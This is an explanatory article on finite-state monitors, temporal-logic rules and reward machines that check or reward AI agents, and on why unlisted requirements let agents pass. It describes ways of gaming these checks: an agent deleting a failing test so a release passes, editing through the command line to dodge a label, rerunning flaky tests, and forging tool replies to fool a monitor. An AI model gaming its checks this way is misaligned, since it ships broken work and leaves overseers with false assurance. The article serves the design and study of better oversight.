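# What finite-state monitors miss: unlisted requirements in checks and rewards for AI agents

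## How a finite-state monitor checks or rewards an agent

A customer-service agent built on a language model may pay refunds only after a supervisor has approved them. A monitor reads the log of the agent's session and checks whether an approval comes before the first refund.

Finite-state monitoring comes from computer security and program verification. Researchers now apply it to AI agents that act through tools such as payment systems, databases and command lines. These checks are attractive because they take little computation, always give the same result for the same log, and don't need a second model's judgment. How much a check covers depends on how its designer built it.

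### Traces, labels and automata

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and the results it received in one run, including tool names, arguments and pages of returned text. To convert traces into input for the monitor, the monitor's designer first fixes a finite set P of *propositions*, which are named yes-or-no facts such as "approved" or "refund". The designer also supplies a *labelling function* L, which maps the event eₜ at step t to a label σₜ = L(eₜ), the subset of P that is true at that step. The monitor receives only these labels, so it cannot use any other information in the trace. L may be a single line of code that compares a tool's name with "issue_refund", or it may be an image classifier.

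The labels then go to a *deterministic finite automaton*, which consists of a finite set Q of states, a start state q₀, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ: Q × 2^P → Q, where 2^P is the set of all possible labels. "Deterministic" means the current state and the next label determine exactly one next state. The current state is the automaton's only memory of earlier labels. The automaton accepts a trace if the last label leaves it in an accepting state.

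The refund rule needs three states. The automaton starts in *waiting*. An approval moves it to *cleared*, where it stays, while a refund during *waiting* moves it to *violated*, where it also stays. Both *waiting* and *cleared* are accepting, since a session without any refund breaks no rule. A short session runs as follows:

| Step | What happened | Label | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looked up the order | none | waiting |
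| 2 | The agent asked the supervisor, who agreed | approved | cleared |
| 3 | The agent paid the customer $30 | refund | cleared |
| 4 | The agent wrote to the customer | none | cleared |

The automaton accepts. Without step 2, the payment would have moved it from *waiting* to *violated*, and a later approval would have left it there.

Now suppose that the agent adds a fifth step and pays out another $3,000. The automaton stays in *cleared*, because one approval permits refunds for the rest of the session. If the operator wanted one approval per refund, the designer could redraw a single arrow so that a refund leads from *cleared* back to *waiting*. This repair is easy because P already includes approvals and refunds. But P has no proposition for the amount, so redrawing arrows can't make the automaton respond to it. Two sessions that differ only in the amount have the same labels and take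 the automaton through the same states.

### Rules in temporal logic

Few people want to draw automata by hand, and a drawing of a large policy would be unreadable, so designers often write their rules in *linear temporal logic on finite traces*, or LTLf. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) analyses LTLf in detail. The logic adds operators for time to "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if–then" (→). ○φ means that there is a next step and φ holds there. φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or at some later step and that φ holds at every step until then. ◇φ and □φ abbreviate formulas built from these operators. ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and □φ means that φ holds at every step from now to the end of the trace.

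Three formulas cover much of what operators ask for:

- **(¬refund U approved) ∨ □¬refund.** Never a refund before an approval. The second half is necessary because "until" on its own would demand that an approval actually arrive, and the rule would then fail every session in which nobody asked for money back.
- **□(refund → ◇confirmed).** A refund is always followed by a confirmation to the customer.
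- **¬◇(refund ∧ ○◇(refund ∧ ○◇refund)).** At most two refunds; more literally, there is no refund with a later refund that has a still later refund after it.

Every LTLf formula compiles to a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. The first formula gives the three-state machine above. The second needs two states, *nothing owed* (accepting) and *confirmation owed* (not accepting). The third needs four states, for zero, one, two, and more than two refunds.

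Automata can express somewhat more than LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a trace of even length, which a two-state automaton can check but no LTLf formula can describe. A more practical limit is that both can count only up to a fixed number. They can check "at most two refunds", but not "never more refunds than approvals" in a session of any length, because the difference between the two counts can grow past any fixed number of states. A designer can get round this by keeping a running total outside the automaton and passing it only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the total is still within the limit, but this leaves even more for the labelling function to compute.

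### Verdicts before the end of the run

The first and third formulas differ from the second in when a monitor can establish a violation. Once the agent has paid a refund without approval, nothing it does later can make the trace comply. A rule of this type is called a *safety* rule. Every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning, called a prefix, that is enough to establish the violation whatever follows. In the automaton, such a prefix leads to a state from which no accepting state can be reached.

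The confirmation rule is a *response* rule. After a refund, the automaton is in the state *confirmation owed*, which is not accepting, but the next message may still provide the confirmation. Until the session ends, the only correct verdict is "pending". If the session ends without a confirmation, the agent has violated the rule. Designers can turn a response rule into a safety rule by adding a deadline ("a confirmation within three steps of the refund"), but an agent that confirms on the fourth step then fails.

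This distinction sets a hard limit on monitors that work by stopping a program. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that watch the steps of one execution and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. These include firewalls and most of the enforcement mechanisms in operating systems. He argued that any policy they enforce must meet three conditions. First, the policy must apply to each execution separately, because the mechanism observes only the current one. Second, if a prefix of an execution is rejected, every extension of it must be rejected too, because the mechanism has no information about later steps and the program might halt before correcting the violation. Third, any rejection must come after finitely many steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so no mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy that is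 not a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, which resembles the refund desk, a customer pays and the policy then forbids the seller to do anything except deliver the service. An automaton can enforce this, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop. It also cannot enforce information-flow policies, because whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the program would have produced in other possible runs, and the monitor observes only one run.

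A halting monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce "Nobody waits longer than so many seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program stops. The rule becomes enforceable if the designer counts execution steps instead of seconds. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, which builds on Schneider's work, describes automata that can insert or suppress actions without ending the program. It shows that they enforce a precisely defined class of policies that includes all the policies Schneider's monitors can enforce. In principle, a monitor that can insert actions could send the missing confirmation itself.

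All of this assumes that someone has written the rule down correctly, which Schneider recognized as a separate difficulty. His simplest automaton forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. He pointed out that it captures this requirement only if the proposition for "send" covers every way the program can send something, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the designer overlooks one, the program can still use it to send messages after reading a file, even though the automaton itself is correct.

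### Paying on the transitions

A monitor can also provide rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number as a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state of the environment, the action, and the resulting state. This is awkward for a task such as "fetch coffee, then bring it to the office", where the agent should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it has already picked up coffee.

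Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *reward machine* to deal with such tasks. In their first version the reward depended on the pair of states between which the machine moved. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a longer treatment whose journal version followed in 2022, gave a cleaner definition. In its simple form, over a set P of propositions, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ where

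- U is a finite set of states and u₀ the initial one;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the episode;
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function;
- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function.

At each step, the machine reads a label σ. From state u, it outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and moves to state δᵤ(u, σ). The machine is therefore a finite-state monitor with a reward attached to each transition. In the general form, δᵣ returns a reward function for the step instead of a single number.

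Their running example is a small office laid out as a grid. Picking up coffee moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ and gives no reward. Reaching the office while the machine is in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode with no reward. An agent that learns from this machine has a reason to walk around the decorations because the designers made "decoration" a proposition. If they had left it out, an agent that walked through the decorations would have received the same reward.

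The machine's state supplies the memory that an ordinary reward function lacks. If the agent chooses its actions based on both the environment's state and the machine's state, the reward again depends only on the current step, and standard learning methods apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up learning. A learner that can inspect the machine can work out from a single experience what reward it would have received in every machine state, and update its estimates for all of them at once. Like any finite-state automaton, the machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of past events.

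### Blocking, grading and training

An operator can use the same rule at three different points, and mistakes in the rule have different consequences at each.

To block actions live, the monitor sits between the agent and its tools and checks each proposed call before it executes. At that point it has only a prefix of the run, without the call's result. Safety rules suit this use, but a response rule can produce little more than a reminder. An alarm on a harmless call immediately holds up legitimate work.

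Grading happens after the trace is finished, so response rules get a definite verdict, and that verdict isn't needed within milliseconds. But it comes too late to stop an action such as a payment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses one compiled checker for both blocking and grading. The main risk in grading is that someone reading the score may take "broke none of the encoded rules" to mean "did the job well".

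In training, the monitor's output is used to adjust the agent. A rule missing from a live block lets a particular bad action through if the agent happens to attempt it, but if the same rule is missing from a reward machine, training shifts the agent, over many runs, towards whatever the machine does reward. How far the agent then departs from the designer's intention is an empirical question, but the risk is clearly greater than with a live block.

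### Machines written by language models

Reward machines used to require an expert to specify both the automaton and the labelling function. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all deep-learning work with formal task languages relies on labelling functions built by hand from the simulator. They instead train a labelling function on labelled example runs.

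Language models now write much of the automaton and its supporting code. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a plain-language task description and an image of the environment. It returns the automaton, Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person may approve or correct the result. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent trained with such an automaton progressed through wood, stone and iron to a diamond, while the same learning algorithm without the automaton made hardly any progress.

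*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) works without access to the simulator's code. A language model writes the propositions and the machine, and a vision-language model decides from images which propositions hold. Because the vision-language model makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for each machine state and updates these probabilities using estimates of how often the labels are wrong. This is a sensible defence against misread propositions, but it does not help when no proposition exists for a requirement.

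As monitors become easier to write, operators will presumably write more and longer ones, but this alone will not make their instructions capture everything they want. The operator of the refund desk also wants the money to reach the right customer, in the right amount, for a genuine claim, and wants the customer to receive a correct explanation. Some of these wishes could be turned into propositions in an hour, but for others it is hard to say what the labelling function would test. Wishes that no proposition or rule of the monitor expresses are *unlisted requirements*, and an agent can ignore all of them and still end its session in an accepting state. How do unlisted requirements affect checks and rewards?

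## A software-release monitor worked by hand: what it cannot tell apart

Some software teams let an agent fix a fault and release the corrected code to customers if the automated tests pass and a reviewer approves the change. Both checks must come after the last edit, because a test result for older code doesn't show whether the released code passes. An automaton that monitors this rule fits in a six-row table, so a reader can find by hand runs that it treats alike but the team would judge very differently.

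### The automaton

The propositions are *edit* (the agent changed a file), *pass* (the test suite ran and reported success), *approve* (the reviewer approved the change) and *deploy* (the agent released the code). Each step is one tool call, and at most one proposition holds at each step. If none holds, the state stays the same. The automaton starts in *unchecked*, and its only accepting state is *released*. A run covers a single release, so nothing after the first deployment affects the verdict.

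| State | edit | pass | approve | deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchecked | unchecked | tested | reviewed | violated |
| tested | unchecked | tested | ready | violated |
| reviewed | unchecked | ready | reviewed | violated |
| ready | unchecked | ready | ready | released |
| released | released | released | released | released |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Any edit before deployment sends the automaton back to *unchecked*. The operator can block actions live by refusing every call that would lead to *violated*. The designer can turn the automaton into a reward machine by assigning a reward of 1 to the transition from *ready* to *released* and 0 to all others.

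The table has no proposition for a failing test run, an omission its designer could easily overlook. If the suite passes and then fails on the same code, the automaton stays in *tested*. An agent with an unreliable test can therefore rerun the suite until it passes once. The designer could add a proposition *fail* that leads from *tested* to *unchecked* and from *ready* to *reviewed*.

### Two runs with the same labels

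Suppose an online shop's checkout code applies a discount twice, causing one of its 212 tests to fail. Two agents are asked to get a fix released.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Label | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests; one fails | Runs the tests; one fails | none | unchecked |
| 2 | Corrects the discount calculation | Deletes the failing test | edit | unchecked |
| 3 | Runs the tests; all 212 pass | Runs the tests; all 211 pass | pass | tested |
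| 4 | The reviewer reads the change and approves | The reviewer skims the change and approves | approve | ready |
| 5 | Releases the code | Releases the code | deploy | released |

The automaton accepts both runs, and the reward machine gives each a reward of 1. After run B, customers still get the discount twice, and the team has lost the test that detected the fault. A careful reviewer would have rejected the change, but the label records only that it was approved. Real coding agents sometimes do what the agent did in run B.

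The same thing happens with every monitor of this type. Let two traces have the same label sequence σ₁, …, σₙ.

1. Both start in u₀, and if both are in state u before step t, both move to δ(u, σₜ), so they are in the same state after every step.
2. The verdict depends only on the last state, and the reward at step t is δᵣ(u, σₜ), so both traces get the same verdict and the same rewards.

The second line assumes a simple reward machine, because the reward functions in a general one may use details that the labels omit. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also holds for an automaton with a billion states, or for any deterministic program whose only input is the labels.

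Research on reward machines usually assumes that this problem does not arise. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*: the labelling function must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. The coffee task meets this condition because it consists only of the labelled events. The release labels do not meet it if the team wants to reward run A and not run B.

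A monitor unavoidably merges some runs, and most of this merging is harmless. Four propositions give 16 possible labels, so five steps give at most 16⁵, or about a million, label sequences. A 40-character line of code, written with 95 printable characters, can take about 10⁷⁹ forms. A monitor is useful because it ignores nearly all of these differences. Merging causes problems when two runs share a label sequence but differ in something the operator cares about.

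Let V(τ) be the value of a trace τ to the operator, and write L(τ) = w if labelling τ step by step gives the sequence w. When the monitor accepts w, acceptance alone guarantees a value of only

min { V(τ) : L(τ) = w },

which is the value of the worst run with those labels. One run with the labels of A and B hard-codes the right price for the one order in the test. Another corrects the discount properly and also copies the customer database to a public folder during the same edit. Such runs may be rare, and an operator who knows the agent well may reasonably expect something close to run A. That expectation then rests on knowledge of the agent, which the monitor did not supply.

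### No proposition exists

A monitor can miss a requirement for several reasons, and each needs a different repair. In run B, it misses the removal of a test because the set P has no proposition for it. The designer can add the proposition *test removed*, which is true when an edit lowers the number of tests, and a state that the automaton leaves only after a separate approval. Runs A and B then have different labels and can get different verdicts.

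An agent might instead keep all 212 tests and change the expected price in one of them to the wrong amount. That run still has the same labels as run A, so the designer needs another proposition to separate the two. Each useful proposition splits a set of runs that had the same labels, and the guarantee then depends on the worst run in a smaller set. By the proof above, adding states without adding to the original four propositions would not help. Such gaps also matter in practice. On a customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues attributed almost all of the violations their checker missed to absent rules and almost none to misread events.

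This repair is harder for other requirements. For example, the team may want the corrected code to be easy for the next engineer to understand. There is no agreed test for that, so the designer can easily name the proposition but may not know what its labelling function should compute.

### The labels are wrong

A correct rule can also fail because one of its propositions gets the wrong value. Suppose the labelling function sets *edit* only when the agent calls its file-editing tool. If the agent changes a file through the command line instead, *edit* is not set, the automaton stays in *ready*, and the agent can release code that nobody has tested or reviewed. The designer needs a better way to detect edits, such as comparing the code's digital fingerprint before and after every tool call.

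Labels may also go astray on their way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, model four such faults and ask which properties are immune to each of them. The release automaton can serve as a test case:

- In a *stutter*, a label arrives twice. This never changes the release verdict, because the second copy of any label leaves the automaton where the first copy put it. A limit of two refunds has no such immunity, since a repeated label counts as another refund.
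- In a *loss*, a label disappears. If an *edit* after the approval goes missing, the automaton accepts an unchecked release. If *pass* goes missing, it rejects a proper one.
- In an *out-of-order* fault, two neighbouring labels change places. The sequence pass, edit, approve, deploy breaks the rule, but after a swap of the first two labels the automaton accepts it.
- In a *corruption*, one label replaces another, for example when an edit arrives as a pass.

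A larger automaton can reduce the harm from random errors. Suppose the sensor wrongly reports success on 5% of test runs with faulty code, and these errors are independent. If the automaton requires two passes in a row, a pair of runs with faulty code will meet that requirement only 0.25% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a systematic error, such as a labelling function that searches the output for "passed" and so reports "211 passed, 1 failed" as a success.

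Parac and colleagues handle sensor noise by computing the probability that an event occurred, given the sensor's output, and learning a reward machine from the uncertain event histories. Agents trained with the learned machines performed about as well as agents trained with handcrafted ones. The method needs a realistic estimate of how the sensor fails, and a designer who has never thought of command-line edits will not have one.

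### The rule needs unbounded memory

A finite automaton may lack the memory that a rule requires, even with perfect labels and the right propositions. Suppose the agent opens tickets for problems it finds during the release and must close every one before the run ends. The propositions are *open* and *close*, and the number of tickets is unlimited.

Let openⁱ mean i openings in a row, and suppose i < j. If i closings follow openⁱ, no ticket is left open, so the automaton must accept. If i closings follow openʲ, j − i tickets are left open, so it must reject. The automaton must therefore be in different states after openⁱ and openʲ, because from the same state it would give the same verdict after the same closings. This holds for every pair i < j, so the automaton would need infinitely many states, and no finite automaton can check the rule. In automata theory, the set of acceptable label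 sequences is said to be not *regular*.

Adding states helps if the team accepts a limit on how many tickets can be open at once. If the limit is 20, the automaton needs 21 states to count from 0 to 20 and one more for runs that break the limit. A counter outside the automaton removes the limit, as it would for refunds and approvals. Xiao and colleagues' checker uses such counters.

A counter does not record which tickets were opened or closed. If an agent opens tickets 7 and 8 and then calls the closing tool twice on ticket 7, the counts match even though ticket 8 is still open. To catch this error, the designer needs registers that store ticket numbers, or a logic that can refer to them. In first-order temporal logic, the rule becomes ∀x □(open(x) → ◇close(x)), which means that whenever the agent opens a ticket x, it later closes that same ticket.

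*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that first-order rules can make finer distinctions when the trace contains the necessary relations or times, but that they then depend on content that an attacker can write into the trace. For example, if the monitor takes ticket numbers from the text of a tool's reply, an attacker might forge a reply that lists ticket 8 as closed.

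### The requirement is a matter of degree

The team also wants the checkout page to load quickly after the release. A designer can define *fast* as "under 300 milliseconds", but then 40 and 299 milliseconds get the same label, while 299 and 301 get opposite ones. Adding propositions for 100 and 200 milliseconds makes the scale finer, and a reward machine can give higher rewards for faster bands. With enough propositions and transitions, a finite machine can approximate a bounded measurement as closely as the designer likes, but it still can't distinguish values within a band.

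Checking a limit on the failure rate takes more memory. Suppose that at most two of the last ten releases may fail. An automaton can check this by storing each of the last ten outcomes, which takes up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The same encoding for the last thousand releases would need up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

A numeric monitor avoids the encoding by returning a measurement. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that estimate, after each decision in a long sequence, how biased the system has been so far, with statistical bounds on the error. They assume the system behaves like a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state.

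Load times and approval rates are easy to measure. If the team wants release notes that customers find clear, a person or a model has to grade their clarity first. A judge model could score the notes from 1 to 10, and a numeric monitor could average the scores, but any bias in the judge would also bias the average.

### The requirement compares several runs

Some requirements can only be checked by comparing runs. For example, the operator of the refund desk may want customers with the same claim to receive the same amount. One log shows that the agent paid $30 for a broken kettle, but it doesn't show what other customers with broken kettles received. That log alone is therefore not enough to check whether the customers were treated equally.

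Clarkson and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A *trace property* is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of the system's traces belongs to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets. In their example, requiring the mean response time in each execution to be below one second is a trace property, but requiring the mean over all executions to be below one second is a hyperproperty and not a trace property.

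Suppose a system has four executions with one request each, and one of the requests takes 1.8 seconds. If the other three take 0.5 seconds each, the overall mean is 0.825 seconds and the system satisfies the second policy. If they take 0.9 seconds each, the mean is 1.125 seconds and the system violates it. The slow execution is identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only that execution cannot give the right verdict for both.

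The monitor does worse on equal treatment, which requires any two runs τ and τ′ in the log with the same claim to have the same payment. A log with only one run always satisfies this rule, because τ and τ′ are then the same run. A monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never raise any alarm. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a privacy rule under which an assistant's disclosures must not depend on information that its task does not authorize it to use. The result holds for any decision procedure, so replacing the automaton with a language model that reads the full trace would not help.

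An operator who accepts false alarms can impose a stricter rule on each run. For example, requiring the desk to pay exactly $30 for every broken kettle guarantees equal payments, and an ordinary monitor can check this rule once it has propositions for the claim and the amount. The monitor will also reject a desk that pays everyone $25, even though that desk treats its customers equally.

The more direct repair is to compare runs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores every past decision as an input x with its output z. When a new decision arrives, the monitor searches for earlier inputs within a distance ε of the new one whose outputs differ from the new output by more than δ, and returns any conflicting cases for a person to examine. Joining the runs into one long sequence makes unequal treatment a violation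 that no later decision can undo. A monitor with a fixed number of states cannot store every past decision if the range of cases is unlimited. Comparing groups of customers instead of individuals requires keeping only a few statistics.

Comparison also has limits. Somebody must choose the distances, and so decide which claims count as alike. A clean record shows only that no conflict arose among the customers who happened to come. If the agent's behaviour is partly random, two customers may receive different amounts by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that, in that case, even a monitor that samples many runs can provide only statistical evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on something it should ignore.

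### What a longer list costs

The release automaton has four states before deployment because it must track which of two milestones have occurred since the last edit: neither, the tests, the review, or both. If a task has n milestones that can occur in any order, an automaton that accepts once all of them have occurred needs one state for each subset of milestones, or 2ⁿ states.

All of these states are necessary. For any two different subsets, some milestone m belongs to one and not the other. If every milestone except m then follows, the run that already had m is complete and the other is not, so the automaton must have been in a different state for each subset. If the milestones had to occur in a fixed order, the automaton would need only n + 1 states, because it would only have to track how far the agent had got.

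The designer can also run n small automata side by side. Each tracks one milestone, with one state for "not yet" and one for "done", and the monitor accepts when all of them accept.

| Milestones | States in one automaton | Total states in n small automata |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 80 |

The small automata can still be in 2ⁿ combinations of states, but nobody has to list them, and the program stores only n bits. Xiao and colleagues build their checker this way. For one benchmark, they load between 38 and 65 rules and check each independently, so the report can also show which rule the agent broke. If 38 rules had two states each and did not constrain one another, a merged automaton could need 2³⁸ states, or about 275 billion.

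So the number of states does not rule out a long list of requirements, but the list still has to include the right ones. The small automata all read the same labels, so the equal-labels proof applies to them together as it does to one. If forty of them accept run A, they will also accept run B unless at least one reads a proposition on which the two runs differ.

Automatic analysis of the rules does not reveal missing ones either. Xiao and colleagues test whether all the rules in a library can hold at once, and they extract the smallest sets of rules that conflict. This finds contradictions between written rules, but a missing rule about deleted tests contradicts nothing, so the library passes the analysis without it. Someone on the team has to think of deleted tests before an agent deletes one. Otherwise, the team will learn from the shop's accounts that the discount still applies twice.

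## Where effort goes when only some requirements are rewarded

The release monitor gives the same reward to run A, which corrects the discount, and run B, which deletes the failing test. The equal-labels proof can't be used to predict which of the two an agent will learn to produce, because that depends on how much effort each run takes and on what else influences the agent's behaviour. Economists studied a similar question long before AI agents existed, because employers can often measure only part of the work they pay for.

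### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In a two-task version of their model, an agent puts effort m into a measured task and effort q into an unmeasured one. The agent bears a private cost C(m, q), and the employer receives a benefit B(m, q). The employer observes only x = m + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². It pays the agent αx + β, where α is the strength of the incentive and β is a fixed wage. The agent adjusts both efforts until ∂C/∂m = α and ∂C/∂q = 0. Under the second condition, the agent can still put some effort into the unmeasured task, because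 Holmstrom and Milgrom assume people enjoy work up to a point.

If a higher α leads the agent to add a small unit of m, then q changes by −k, where k = C_mq / C_qq and the subscripts mark second derivatives. When the tasks compete, more work on one makes extra work on the other more costly, so k is positive and q falls. When they are complements, k is negative and q rises. The employer's best incentive is

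α = (B_m − k·B_q) / (1 + rσ²(C_mm − k·C_mq)),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, and B_m and B_q are the benefits of a little more of each effort. Suppose that measurement is perfect (σ² = 0) and that both benefits equal 1. If each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best α is 0.5. If it brings along an extra half unit, the best α is 1.5. At k = 1 the employer should offer no incentive at all, even though the measurement is perfect.

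Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Timeliness is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not. Their model assumes that the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities and that the contractor can move effort freely between the two kinds of work. A bonus for finishing on time would then lead the contractor to put no effort into the unmeasured qualities, so the best contract pays a fixed wage.

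Training can favour measured work in the same way when an AI agent's steps, computing time or output length are limited. The advice to pay a fixed wage applies less well to AI agents, because a constant reward gives a learning algorithm nothing to learn from and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. A constant reward may still be better if the agent already works carefully and the available measure is poor.

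*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. It argues that the share of requirements under evaluation falls towards zero as an agent gets more tools, because requirements multiply with combinations of tools while designers add checks roughly tool by tool. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so with one check per tool, the number of checks would be 22% of the number of pairs for ten tools and 2% for a hundred. But the paper assumes that requirements multiply this way. One requirement, such as keeping customer data private, may cover thousands of combinations, and a single check on outgoing data may catch many of the violations.

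### When the reward leaves attributes out

Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer chooses the incentive with the unmeasured task in mind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when a designer sets an incomplete goal and an optimizer pursues it to the end. They make these assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.
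- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them. Formally, a state s is feasible if K(s) ≤ 0, where K is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- The person's true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- The optimizer's goal, the proxy, depends on only J < L attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them.
- The optimizer raises the proxy to its highest feasible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

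Under these assumptions, if the process settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the process could not have settled.

A second theorem shows that optimization pushes utility below any chosen level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Compactness here roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns in every attribute, with some technical conditions, guarantee compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality,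 diversity and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the designers reward, utility may rise at first but eventually falls below its starting level.

Two of the theorem's assumptions matter most for monitors. The resource constraint means that improving one attribute leaves less for every other, which rules out complements and requirements that take no resources to meet. The theorem also assumes that the reward is strictly increasing, but a pass/fail reward stays at 1 however far the agent exceeds the requirement. The theorem therefore applies to a reward that keeps growing with measured work, but not directly to the release monitor.

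### Ten units of effort

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between milestones (m) and quality (q). The work is worth √m + √q to the operator, so each extra unit of effort on either part adds less value than the last.

| Reward and other pressure | m | q | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Reward proportional to m | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Pass mark at m = 4, spare effort goes to quality | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
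| Pass mark at m = 4, pressure to finish fast | 4 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Pass mark at m = 8, spare effort goes to quality | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Pass mark at m = 8, pressure to finish fast | 8 | 0 | 2.83 |

The proportional reward drives quality to its minimum, as the theorem predicts, but the value may rise before it falls. If the agent starts at m = 2 and q = 8, shifting effort to milestones raises the value from 4.24 to 4.47 at the even split, after which it falls to 3.16. An operator who stopped watching early would conclude that the reward worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as the agent proceeds, so that it always rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In this example, the proxy would reward milestones only until the even split.

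A pass mark works differently because the monitor *saturates*, meaning that more milestones earn nothing once m reaches 4. How the agent spends its other six units of effort then depends on something other than the reward. The monitor accepts the run either way, but the result is almost as good as the best split if the agent tends to work carefully, and worse than under the proportional reward if it is under pressure to finish.

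The choice of pass mark also depends on this other influence. Raising the mark from 4 to 8 lowers the value slightly for a careful agent but raises it from 2.00 to 2.83 for a hurried one, so an operator needs to know which kind of agent it has to choose the mark well.

Pressure to finish often comes from the training method, because reinforcement learning commonly discounts later rewards. Suppose each unit of effort takes one step, release earns a reward of 1 regardless of quality, and the discount is 5% per step. Releasing after four steps is worth 0.95⁴ = 0.81, while spending six more steps on quality first reduces this to 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. Training therefore favours skipping the quality work. A penalty for computing time has the same effect.

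In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse saturation in language models during training with automated pass/fail checks. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the check accepts an answer with probability a, and a share h of accepted answers are wrong, the probability of a correct answer is a(1 − h). When a rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and h rises from 10% to 50%, the reward increases by half, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.54 to 0.45.

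Moya and colleagues model training as a smooth climb in a. They find that, among accepted answers, the odds of wrong against correct change at a rate of a(1 − a) times the sum of two terms. The first is never negative and, other things equal, grows with h, because wrong answers that are already common contribute more to each update. The second depends on whether changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. It can be negative and outweigh the first, so h doesn't have to grow.

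The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the check accepts half the answers and about 0.01 when it accepts 99%. If the two terms stay the same, the drift towards errors is about 25 times slower at 99%. But this slowdown doesn't undo earlier changes. If the agent learned to delete tests while its acceptance rate was climbing, the check's reward gives it almost no incentive to stop once nearly every run passes.

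A reward machine that rewards the same event repeatedly may never saturate. In the release automaton, a successful test run in *ready* leads back to *ready*. If a designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every successful test run, while release still earns 1 and ends the run, then with a discount of 5% per step, rerunning the tests forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2, twice as much as releasing the code. An agent that maximizes this reward never releases anything, like a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes.

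*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal has this effect. The final goal has a far larger reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a long stretch without reward, so the policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate goal. A reward machine can avoid this loop by rewarding each milestone only once. But further work on a milestone then earns nothing, as with a pass mark, which again leaves open where the agent's spare effort will go.

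### What makes a reward hackable

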